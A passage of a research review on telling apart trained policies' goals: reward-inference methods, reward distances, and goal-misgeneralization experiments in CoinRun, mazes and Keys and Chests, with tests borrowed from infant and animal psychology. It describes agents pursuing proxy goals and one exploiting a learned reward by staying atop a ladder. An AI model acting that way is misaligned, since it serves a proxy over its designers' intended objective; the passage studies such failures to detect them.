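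The penalty can produce this pattern even when the goals have nothing in common. Suppose three agents start equally far from a coin, a gem and a key. One values only the coin, one only the gem and one only the key. Let R_task be 1 at all three objects, and let the coin-seeker's strategy term be −1 at the gem and the key. Its total reward is then correct, with 1 at the coin and 0 elsewhere. The penalty on this strategy term is almost zero because it counts only the states that the coin-seeker visits, and the coin-seeker stays away from the gem and the key. The other two agents' strategy terms can be constructed in the same way. MSRD could therefore report a large shared reward and negligible strategy terms for three agents with entirely different goals.

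The opposite pattern would also be inconclusive. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the policy from the demonstrator, D is one half and Rᵢ(s, a) equals log πᵢ(a|s). So if the reward can depend on the action, policies that behave differently must have different strategy terms, as in the entropy-regularised model.

The names of MSRD's two parts can also mislead. MSRD assigned the leftward lean of one pendulum strategy to the strategy term. But if that policy returned to the same tilt after every push, the tilt would be an outcome it steers towards, and so part of its goal as defined here.

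### A fairer test of shared and separate rewards

A better test would fit two models to the same policies, one with a single shared reward plus small style terms and the other with a separate reward for each policy. It would then compare their predictions in environments that were not used to fit either model.

The environments used for fitting must include some that distinguish the candidate goals. For coin-seekers and corner-seekers, researchers could fit the models on several coin positions and keep others for the test.

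The style terms also need a limit set in advance. Without one, the shared model can reproduce any set of separate rewards, as the coin, gem and key example shows. One option is to let the style terms depend only on chosen features such as speed or posture. Another is to cap them so that the total style bonus on any route is less than the loss from missing the shared outcome. A preference for the left edge of the grid could then affect which route the agent takes to the coin, but could not make it go to an empty corner instead. The cap has to hold in every state, not just those a policy usually visits.

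The researchers would compute the best behaviour under each inferred reward in the new environment and compare it with what the policy does. They should also test a model that copies the policy's earlier actions, because a reward that predicts no better than copying gives little reason to attribute a goal. If the separate rewards predict better than the shared model, and the improvement comes from environments where the candidate goals call for different behaviour, that is evidence of different goals. If the shared model does as well, a common goal is the simpler explanation for the environments tested.

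The shared reward could do better in this comparison simply because it is fitted to more data. With 20 strategies, each separate reward is fitted to only a twentieth of the demonstrations. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues point out that this makes the separate rewards more ambiguous. Researchers can correct this more easily with trained policies than with people, because they can run the policies until more data improves neither the shared reward nor the separate ones. They could also check the procedure on policies whose goals are known, such as some trained to reach coins and others trained to reach corners.

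Even if separate rewards fit the behaviour clearly better than a shared reward, there might be another explanation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but behave differently because they have different discount factors. Suppose a coin worth 0.5 is two steps away and a coin worth 1 is ten steps away. An agent with γ = 0.99 values them at 0.49 and 0.90 and goes to the far one. An agent with γ = 0.8 values them at 0.32 and 0.11 and goes to the near one. Separate rewards would fit these two agents well, so the comparison should include a model with one reward and a different discount factor for each agent.

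*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method that groups unlabelled demonstrations and infers both individual reward weights and the constraints that apply to everyone. Without inferring the constraints, one might mistake policies' avoidance of a forbidden area for a shared preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with feasible reward sets for several demonstrators without assuming that any of them is optimal. This suits trained policies, which often differ in skill as well as style.

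### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers who have inferred a reward for each policy also need a way to compare the rewards. Subtracting one from the other does not work, because rescaling and shaping can make equivalent rewards look different. Subtraction can also make opposed rewards look similar. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a tiny reward and its negative are close together but favour opposite policies.

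Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both scale and shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping adds something to the reward for entering or leaving a state, the averages cancel it. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

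One of their examples shows why this can reveal more than behaviour does. Two rewards on a 3×3 grid produced the same best policy when every move succeeded, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. One of them gave a large penalty for falling off a "cliff", so when moves could slip, its best policy took a different row to stay away from the edge.

The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which transitions researchers use to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except that it was higher at a remote spot in a maze. The distance was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, which never went near the spot, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that with wider coverage, EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where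 its values are unreliable.

STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, uses the transition probabilities of a particular environment. One version replaces the reward for each action with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the expected return of a fixed reference policy, such as one that moves at random. This is how much better action a is than the reference policy's average choice. After rescaling, the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Skalse and colleagues tested it on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, measuring how much an agent would lose by optimising one reward when the other was correct. STARC's correlation with this loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

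For questions about goals, the choice of environment matters more than this improvement. If the coin is always in the top-right corner, a coin reward and a corner reward rank all policies identically, so the STARC distance between them is zero. The distance is positive once the coin moves. Under entropy regularisation, comparing rewards in the environment where they were inferred adds nothing to a comparison of behaviour. The rewards that fit one policy there differ only by averaged shaping terms, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also sets out. STARC ignores these terms, so the distance between two policies' rewards depends only on how the policies behave. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers can use the transitions of a different test environment instead.

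Researchers also need a baseline for judging the distance between inferred rewards. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it. The true distance was zero, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reward and its exact opposite. Researchers comparing two policies should therefore infer each policy's reward more than once and check that the distance between policies exceeds the distance between repeated estimates for the same policy. Even then, the distance may reflect a difference in style, so it is more useful to ask whether optimising one policy's reward would still achieve the outcome that the other policy seeks.

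### Training a new policy on the inferred reward

Another check is to freeze the inferred reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. Gleave and colleagues did this with AIRL, which MSRD builds on, in a maze where the agent had to go round a wall. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19, and the policy that AIRL trained alongside its inferred reward did about as well, at −5.43. But new policies trained on the frozen reward averaged −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 after the wall had moved. The inferred reward was adequate only for the transitions made by the policy trained alongside it. MSRD's success at reproducing strokes and gaits also came from policies trained alongside the rewards, so it doesn't show whether those rewards could train a new policy from scratch.

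In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found similar failures with rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer improved it but made new agents trained on its reward worse. They suggest that the comparisons came to cover mostly good running, so the reward gave little guidance to an agent just starting to learn. Such failures can be avoided. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards were near-optimal in three simulated environments, although in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

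Retraining in a changed environment is a stronger check because a wrong reward can produce the right behaviour under the original conditions. If moves never slipped, both rewards on the 3×3 grid would produce the right behaviour, but at most one could correctly predict how an agent would respond to the risk of slipping.

However, the original policy must still be able to observe the change and remain competent after it. A network trained where moves never slip cannot detect that they now do. In the maze, policies trained with the wall in its first position ran straight into it after it moved.

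Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a purely descriptive reward, which rewards a policy for taking the actions it already takes. This reward will also pass the test, whatever the transitions are. Researchers can guard against this by letting the reward depend only on outcomes, or by testing in states absent from the data used to infer the reward.

### Inferring rewards from language models

Recent work applies these methods to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model is trained to score well on it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the reward from the answers alone. For each prompt, they took one answer from the trained model and several from the same model before RLHF, and trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer. They used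 the network's score as the inferred reward.

They tested this with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then retrained the original model on each inferred reward. With GPT-4 as judge, the retrained model's answers won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons against the RLHF model's, where 50 percent would mean no preference. But in a comparison of methods, retraining reduced the statistical distance to the RLHF model by only about half, from 0.046 to 0.024.

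This is good evidence that the inferred reward captured much of what RLHF had rewarded. But the retraining used the same starting model and the same training settings, so it was not a test under changed conditions. The theory behind the method also defines the reward of an answer as

R = β log(π_trained / π_before) + a constant for each prompt

where the two probabilities are those of the answer after and before RLHF, and β is a scale factor. This describes how training changed the model's behaviour. Two models that RLHF had changed in different ways would receive different rewards by definition, even if they differed only in tone. To find out whether they had different goals, researchers would have to test the inferred rewards on new kinds of prompt where the candidate goals favour different answers.

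*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, and it identifies unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred objective should not be trusted. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pairs of answers that an earlier inferred reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. Both papers tested their methods on making models less toxic. A distribution is better than a single estimate for comparing two policies, because it can show that both are still compatible with the same goal even when their best single estimates differ.

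## Behaviour when training and test conditions differ

Inferring a reward requires assumptions about how a policy plans, and it cannot distinguish goals that would produce the same behaviour in the observed environments. Researchers can instead run two trained policies, without further training, in an environment unlike the one they trained in. If one policy goes to a coin and the other to an empty corner, their goals probably differ. But policies with the same goal can also end up in different places if one fails to navigate the new environment, or if there are two equally good ways to achieve the goal.

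### When a difference in behaviour counts as evidence

A difference in behaviour is evidence of different goals only to the extent that it would be less likely if the goals were the same. Suppose two competent coin-seekers would finish in different places in 5 percent of test levels, while a coin-seeker and a corner-seeker would do so in 80 percent. Seeing two policies finish apart in one level then favours different goals by 16 to 1. If the levels are so unfamiliar that both policies often get lost, the figures might be 60 and 75 percent, and the same observation would favour different goals by only 1.25 to 1. If the coin is still in the corner, competent policies finish in the same place whichever goal they have. The test is therefore informative only if both policies remain competent and the candidate goals lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

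A policy that earns a high return in training may still lose its skills when conditions change. One useful control is to make the same change while the candidate goals still favour the same behaviour, for example by using new maze layouts with the coin still in the corner. A policy that fails there has lost its ability to navigate, whichever goal it was pursuing. When the goals favour different behaviour, the measure of competence should not assume that one of them is correct. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the average length of a run that ended when the agent reached either of two objects. Trained agents took about 4 steps and an agent moving at random took 96, so an agent that reached the "wrong" object in 5 steps was clearly competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an average can mislead, since an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the others could average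 200.

The following procedure covers the possible results:

| Result in the changed environment | What to check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One or both policies wander, get stuck or die | Whether they also fail when the same change keeps the candidate goals together | If so, this is a capability failure and no evidence about goals, so try a milder change |
| Both behave in the same way | Whether the candidate goals call for different behaviour here | If they do, the policies agree as far as these candidates are concerned. If they don't, the test was uninformative |
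| Both reach the same outcome by different routes | Whether they still reach it when it moves or the usual routes close | If so, the difference is stylistic |
| Each competently reaches a different outcome | Whether this happens across many levels, and whether one shared goal would accept either outcome | If it recurs and no shared goal explains it, the difference is motivational |

Competence comes first because the other rows of the table mean little without it. When the coin is in the centre cell of the 5×5 grid, A goes up two cells and then right two, while B goes right two and then up two, so they differ only in route. C climbs the left edge and follows the top row to the empty corner, so it acts competently but reaches a different destination. If something pushes D off its memorised path, it ends up in the wrong row, which is a capability failure.

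### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. Their CoinRun agent started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. They trained it on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. The layouts varied, so the agent could not just memorise a sequence of moves. When they put the coin in a random accessible place, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin.

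An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so a raw success rate is hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. A simple rule that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 percent. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, also found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The agent may therefore have been weakly attracted to the coin, but the coin was clearly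 not what mainly guided it.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* describes another CoinRun agent that behaves the same way. The agent was most uncertain about which action to take at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and was rarely uncertain when it passed the displaced coin. The paper suggests that the network does not represent the coin. If so, it would be misleading to say the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin, because the coin plays no part in its decisions. Its goal still differs from that of a coin-seeking agent, because the two agents steer towards different outcomes.

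Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and a larger share reduced it further. If an agent that ignored the coin still got it in about half of the levels where it was placed randomly, as in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent would lose only about 1 percent of the training reward. Two policies could therefore have almost the same training score and different goals, even though the training levels contained evidence that distinguished those goals.

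In their maze experiment, where the agent went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese, agents kept relying on the proxy despite more contrary evidence. They trained further agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner and varied the size of the region. Agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. A policy can evidently pursue an outcome that only roughly matched the rewarded one during training.

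### When a means becomes an end

The coin and the end of the level happened to be in the same place. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, the proxy was a means to the rewarded outcome. An agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an agent could do well by collecting all the keys it could find and opening chests along the way.

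They then tested the agent on mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the run there with chests still unopened.

The agent collected keys as a strategy during training. In the test mazes, which it had not seen before, it still found its way to keys even when collecting them was no longer useful. Collecting keys therefore fits the definition of a goal used here. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests.

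Another explanation is that the agent was seeking chests but acting as if keys were still scarce. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the same ambiguity in people. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but believe they are good for her. For the agent, a maze with keys but no chests would be a useful test, because keys have no use there even if they are scarce. The episodes with the inventory are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the agent may have mistaken the display for keys it could reach, which would be a failure of perception.

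Marklund and colleagues show how much harm a small confusion between means and ends can do. They consider a reward function r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V of each state, meaning the future reward that the state makes possible:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

The number β measures the degree of confusion. The example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1 and a final state with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the intermediate state it can stay or move to the final state, which returns it to waiting.

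With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the intermediate state, the cycle earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy for the mistaken reward therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. They prove that however small β is, this happens whenever M is large enough and ε small enough.

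The example depends on the agent being able to visit the useful, poorly rewarded state without limit but not being able to visit the highly rewarded state often. Both conditions held in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder to get the key it needed to complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, while the agent could earn the learned reward indefinitely at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there.

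This analysis concerns faulty reward functions, whereas the reward in Keys and Chests was correct and given only for opening chests. It therefore doesn't explain why that agent came to pursue keys, but it does help predict when such a goal will be easy to detect. If a maze has a fixed number of keys, a key-seeker eventually runs out of them and may then open the chests. At the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a delay of 50 steps reduces a chest's value by only about 5 percent, so the detour may be hard to detect from return alone. A better test environment would let the agent keep pursuing the means, such as collecting keys, indefinitely after it has become useless.

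Policies that differ only in how they pursue a goal during training can come to pursue different goals when conditions change. Suppose one policy gathers keys before opening any chests, while another opens a chest as soon as it has a key. In the training mazes, the two seem to differ only in method. In mazes with surplus keys, the first policy may keep collecting them while the second ignores them.

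### Comparing agents with devices

These interpretations depend on someone judging that a policy is acting competently, which is difficult if its goal is unknown. Langosco and colleagues adapted a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that makes the judgement explicit. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. In one, an *agent* is pursuing some goal. In the other, a *device* is following a fixed rule that links what it observes to what it does. They tested the method on a 20×20 grid in five steps:

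1. List the possible goals. They included every accessible cell, plus the goal's actual location, which could change between runs, and gave each the same prior probability.
2. For each goal R, calculate how likely the trajectory would be if an agent took the best move towards R with probability 1 − ε and a random move otherwise. They averaged this over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so they did not need to know how reliable the agent was.
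3. Average over the goals: p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R).
4. Do the same for devices: p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d). Each device d observed only what type of cell lay ahead in the direction of its last move. Devices also made random moves at varying rates.
5. Compare the averages. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

The results were as follows, with lower values in the middle columns indicating a better prediction:

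| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the policy that went to the goal's old position, the mixture of agents made the trajectory about 8 million times more likely than the mixture of devices did. For the capability failure, the mixture of devices was favoured by about 14 to 1, but it didn't explain the behaviour well. Its score was almost exactly what a run of 50 random choices among four moves would get, which is 50 × log 4, or about 69. The 14 to 1 result therefore means only that assuming a goal made the prediction slightly worse.

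The policy with the unintended goal and the one with the intended goal both count as agents. To compare their goals, a researcher has to use the same quantities to work out which goal best explains each policy:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R)

A single run that ends at the goal is consistent with both "go to this cell" and "go to the goal, wherever it is". Several runs with the goal in different places would distinguish between the two. If both policies look like agents, but different goals best explain their behaviour, the pair belongs in the last row of the decision table.

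Langosco and colleagues applied this method to trajectories generated by rule to imitate how a trained policy might behave, not to trained networks. The results therefore support the definition more than its application to CoinRun. They also depend on which devices the comparison includes, since a device that could observe its own position could reproduce any fixed route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

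### Scoring policies on both goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler measure that works with trained networks. They choose a true goal and a proxy goal in advance, then build levels that distinguish between them. A level counts as distinguishing only if pursuing the proxy can reduce the true return by more than a chosen margin, which excludes trivial losses.

One experiment used three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests that usually had 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or had 10 keys and 3 chests. The experiment measured each trained policy's return on ordinary levels, and its true return and proxy return on distinguishing levels. If a policy scores well on ordinary levels and on the proxy but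 poorly on the true goal, it is probably pursuing the proxy. If it scores poorly on everything, it has failed to learn the task.

One of their training methods produced policies that could be mistaken for cases of goal misgeneralization if judged only by the true return on distinguishing levels. The method concentrated training on the levels where the policy scored lowest, which were often mazes in which walls made the cheese unreachable. The resulting policies did badly on distinguishing levels, as a corner-seeker would, but they also did badly on ordinary levels.

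The two returns can also overlap. In the corner maze, the run continues after the mouse reaches the corner, so it can go on to collect the cheese. In the dish maze, reaching either object ends the run, so a policy can earn only one of the rewards if the objects are apart. In Keys and Chests, the proxy was hard to define as a reward, so the measure used instead was the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. There were only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the mouse was collecting too many.

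With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, policies in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10 percent of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The format of the network's input also matters. The main dish experiment marked the dish's position in six input layers and the cheese's in only one. When each had one layer and the task, reward and mazes stayed the same, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

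They propose training policies to minimise their greatest *regret*, where

regret = best achievable return − the policy's return

A policy that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so a training method that searches for high-regret levels will keep training it on those levels. If a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its true return is provably within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the levels considered. This result assumes that the policy can observe the whole level and that the search finds the worst case.

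The regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training in most cases. In the corner maze, all of them avoided the proxy when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. But in Keys and Chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it used past attempts to estimate the best achievable return, and those estimates were poor.

Researchers could use a similar search to compare finished policies. They could look for levels where one policy has low regret on a candidate goal and the other has high regret, then check whether the high-regret policy is competently pursuing something else. This would find informative levels faster than trying changes at random, but they would still need a candidate goal to calculate regret.

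### Variation between training seeds

A result from one trained policy may not apply to another that differs only in its random seed. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization was consistent across several seeds in each of their experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly report averages over seeds, which can hide differences between policies. An average success rate of 50 percent could mean that every policy reaches the cheese half the time, or that half the policies always reach it and the rest never do.

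Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead plotted each agent separately. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background and then offered them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colours, and many had no strong preference. Preferring red went with somewhat worse navigation, but preferring green did not. One of the 512 agents they trained on a white line performed worse than random movement when both lines were a single primary colour. A new seed can therefore change a policy's goal, its competence, or both.

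These findings are compatible if seeds matter most when two features are about equally easy to learn. Yellow is equally strong in the red and green parts of an image, so small differences early in training could decide which one an agent uses. In CoinRun, moving right is probably much easier to learn than recognising a coin, so most seeds would lead to the same proxy. The dish experiment partly supports this, since making one object more prominent pushed policies towards it. But none of these studies measured how evenly matched the features were and used that to predict how much behaviour would vary between seeds.

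Small samples can easily miss unusual policies. If eight seeds all produce the same goal, up to 31 percent of seeds could still produce a different one at the 95 percent confidence level. A researcher would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a goal that occurs in 1 run out of 500.

### Goals that nobody thought to test

All of these experiments started with a suspected proxy. Researchers moved the coin because they suspected the agent was heading for its usual location, and they added keys because they thought an agent might be hoarding them. A policy with a goal that nobody has considered may behave like the others in every test, or it may look incompetent because it scores poorly on both the true goal and the suspected proxy. Even a clear result may fit several descriptions of the goal. The CoinRun agent could have been seeking the right-hand side of the level or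 the wall at the end, and researchers needed another experiment, in which the agent could pass through the wall, to tell these apart.

Two policies can behave alike after some changes of one kind and still differ after others of the same kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested policies on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some policies succeeded at most positions but had "blind spots" where they failed. If a policy failed at five of the 122 positions, someone who tested ten positions at random would miss all five about 65 percent of the time. A blind spot could be a lapse in skill or a remnant of the proxy goal, and the return at that position is not enough to tell which.

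An algorithm might help by suggesting goals that researchers have missed. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method called ACE, which used the rewards from CoinRun training and images from 50 new levels without reward information. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, further training on that reward raised the agent's success rate to 71.70 percent. Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how ACE works. They had also already separated the two goals by moving the coin in the new levels before ACE identified them.

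## Changing one feature of the environment at a time

A new environment usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. When the coin in CoinRun appears somewhere else on a different level, its height, its distance from the start and the obstacles in front of it all change together, and any of these could explain a change in the agent's behaviour. An *intervention* changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. The researcher runs the policy on many levels, runs it again on copies that differ only in that feature, and compares how often some outcome occurs:

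effect = P(outcome | feature changed) − P(outcome | feature unchanged)

When only one feature changes, any difference in behaviour larger than chance must come from that feature. For example, erasing a displaced coin and running the same levels again shows how often the agent crosses that spot anyway. Contact with the coin is evidence that the coin attracts the agent only if it happens more often than this.

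Changing one feature of the environment can still alter two things that might guide a policy. For example, moving a coin from the right of a maze to the left changes both the coin's location and the route the agent must take to it. To find out which of these guides the policy, a researcher needs tests that change one and keep the other the same. Psychologists developed such tests to study infants and animals.

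### Swapping two objects

In experiments the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Once the infants were used to this, Woodward switched the toys' positions. The actor then reached either along a new path to the same toy or along the old path to the other toy. Infants tend to look longer at events that seem new to them, so their looking times showed which change mattered more. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the toy changed than when the path did, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

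*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports a replication with 24 infants. They looked at the new toy for an average of 9.6 seconds and at the new path for 7.3 seconds. Nineteen of the 24 looked longer at the new toy. As *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* explains, the standard interpretation is that infants encode the goal of the action and not just the movement.

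Woodward studied how infants understand an actor, but the same swap can test the actor itself. Suppose a policy always goes to a coin on the left and ignores a gem on the right, and a researcher swaps the two objects. If the policy now goes right, it is following the coin. If it still goes left and reaches the gem, it is following a location or a fixed route.

A policy that passes this test may be avoiding the gem rather than seeking the coin. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that infant research usually assumed that an actor who picks one object wants to approach it, although the actor might want to avoid the other. A researcher can check for this by replacing the gem with other objects, or removing it, and seeing whether the policy still goes to the coin.

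The swap also doesn't show which properties of the coin matter. Spaepen and Spelke (2007) asked in *Will any doll do?* whether 12-month-olds interpret a reach as aimed at one particular object or at any object of its kind. Answering the equivalent question for a policy requires changing the object's colour and shape separately.

### Making an outcome worthless

A policy may go to an object for its own sake or because of what the object leads to. Researchers who study animals tell these cases apart by changing the value of the outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then put the rats off the pellets with injections that made the rats ill after eating them. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without delivering any pellets.

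The lever and the movement stayed the same, and only the value of the pellets had changed. Because the pellets were withheld during the test, the rats couldn't learn from new experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat that presses less must therefore be using what it already knows about the outcome, while one that presses as much as before is acting from habit.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a milder version. For 45 minutes before each test, mice could eat their fill of either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the earned flavour than after eating the other one. They had eaten similar amounts in both conditions, so general fullness doesn't explain the difference.

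Many experiments have found that devaluation reduces pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this happens because heavily trained animals press so steadily that they no longer experience how a change in their pressing changes their reward, not because of the amount of training itself. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training. But extensive training does not always produce habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

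When an animal keeps pressing a lever after its food is devalued, the researcher also has to check that the devaluation worked, because the animal may still want the food. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, devaluation did not reduce lever pressing, but it did reduce visits to the place where the food arrived. The animals evidently valued the food less, so their continued pressing was a habit.

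This test doesn't transfer directly to a trained network, because the network's response to what it observes no longer changes. If a designer stops rewarding coins after training has ended, a coin-seeker will keep collecting them, since it cannot observe the change. The policy must be able to observe the change in value and must have learned in training what the change means. The Keys and Chests environment comes close to this, because a spare key is worthless once every chest has a key, and the agent can see how many chests are left. The agent that hoarded spare keys there had a goal, unlike a rat that merely repeats a movement out of habit, but the goal did not depend on what the keys were for.

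### Passing through the end wall

The CoinRun agent that ignored the displaced coin could have been seeking the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. They reasoned that an agent seeking the wall would stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. If these runs were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that it would stop in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

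This is strong evidence about what the agent does after reaching the wall, but slightly weaker evidence about why it went there. In training, touching the coin ended the run, so a policy that steered towards walls would never have learned what to do on arrival and might also carry on to the right. A level with the wall at the left-hand end and open space on the right would be a more direct test.

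Langosco and colleagues also examined the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The training algorithm uses this estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the finished policy doesn't need it to choose actions. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no significant effect at any stage.

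In the runs with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the agent went past this point. Anyone who had used the critic to identify the policy's goal would have concluded that the policy was seeking the wall and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

The critic's high estimate is a forecast, not a preference. The forecast was correct during training, because an agent next to the end wall was always about to get the coin. A map of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which suggests that the coin had some influence even though its effect was not significant.

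### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues designed another maze experiment to compare two properties of an object, rather than an object and a position as in CoinRun. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position could not serve as a proxy. They then offered it a yellow gem, which had the same colour as the original goal, and a red line, which had the same shape. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get to the gem.

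Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a problem with this result. The network sees a shrunken image of the maze, 64 pixels by 64, and shrinking the image made the line disappear in about half of the levels. The gem disappeared in only about 20 percent. Consider an agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and is equally likely to reach either one first if it can see both or neither. It would reach the gem first in

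0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.65

or 65 percent of runs. The observed 89 percent is still well above this, so the agent probably did favour the gem, but comparing it with 50 percent exaggerates how strongly.

They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, the colours were pure, and the agent could always get to one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which allowed them to train more than 1,000. They first trained 100 agents on a yellow line and then changed only the colour of the line in the test:

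| Choice offered | Result across 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, and others the gem |
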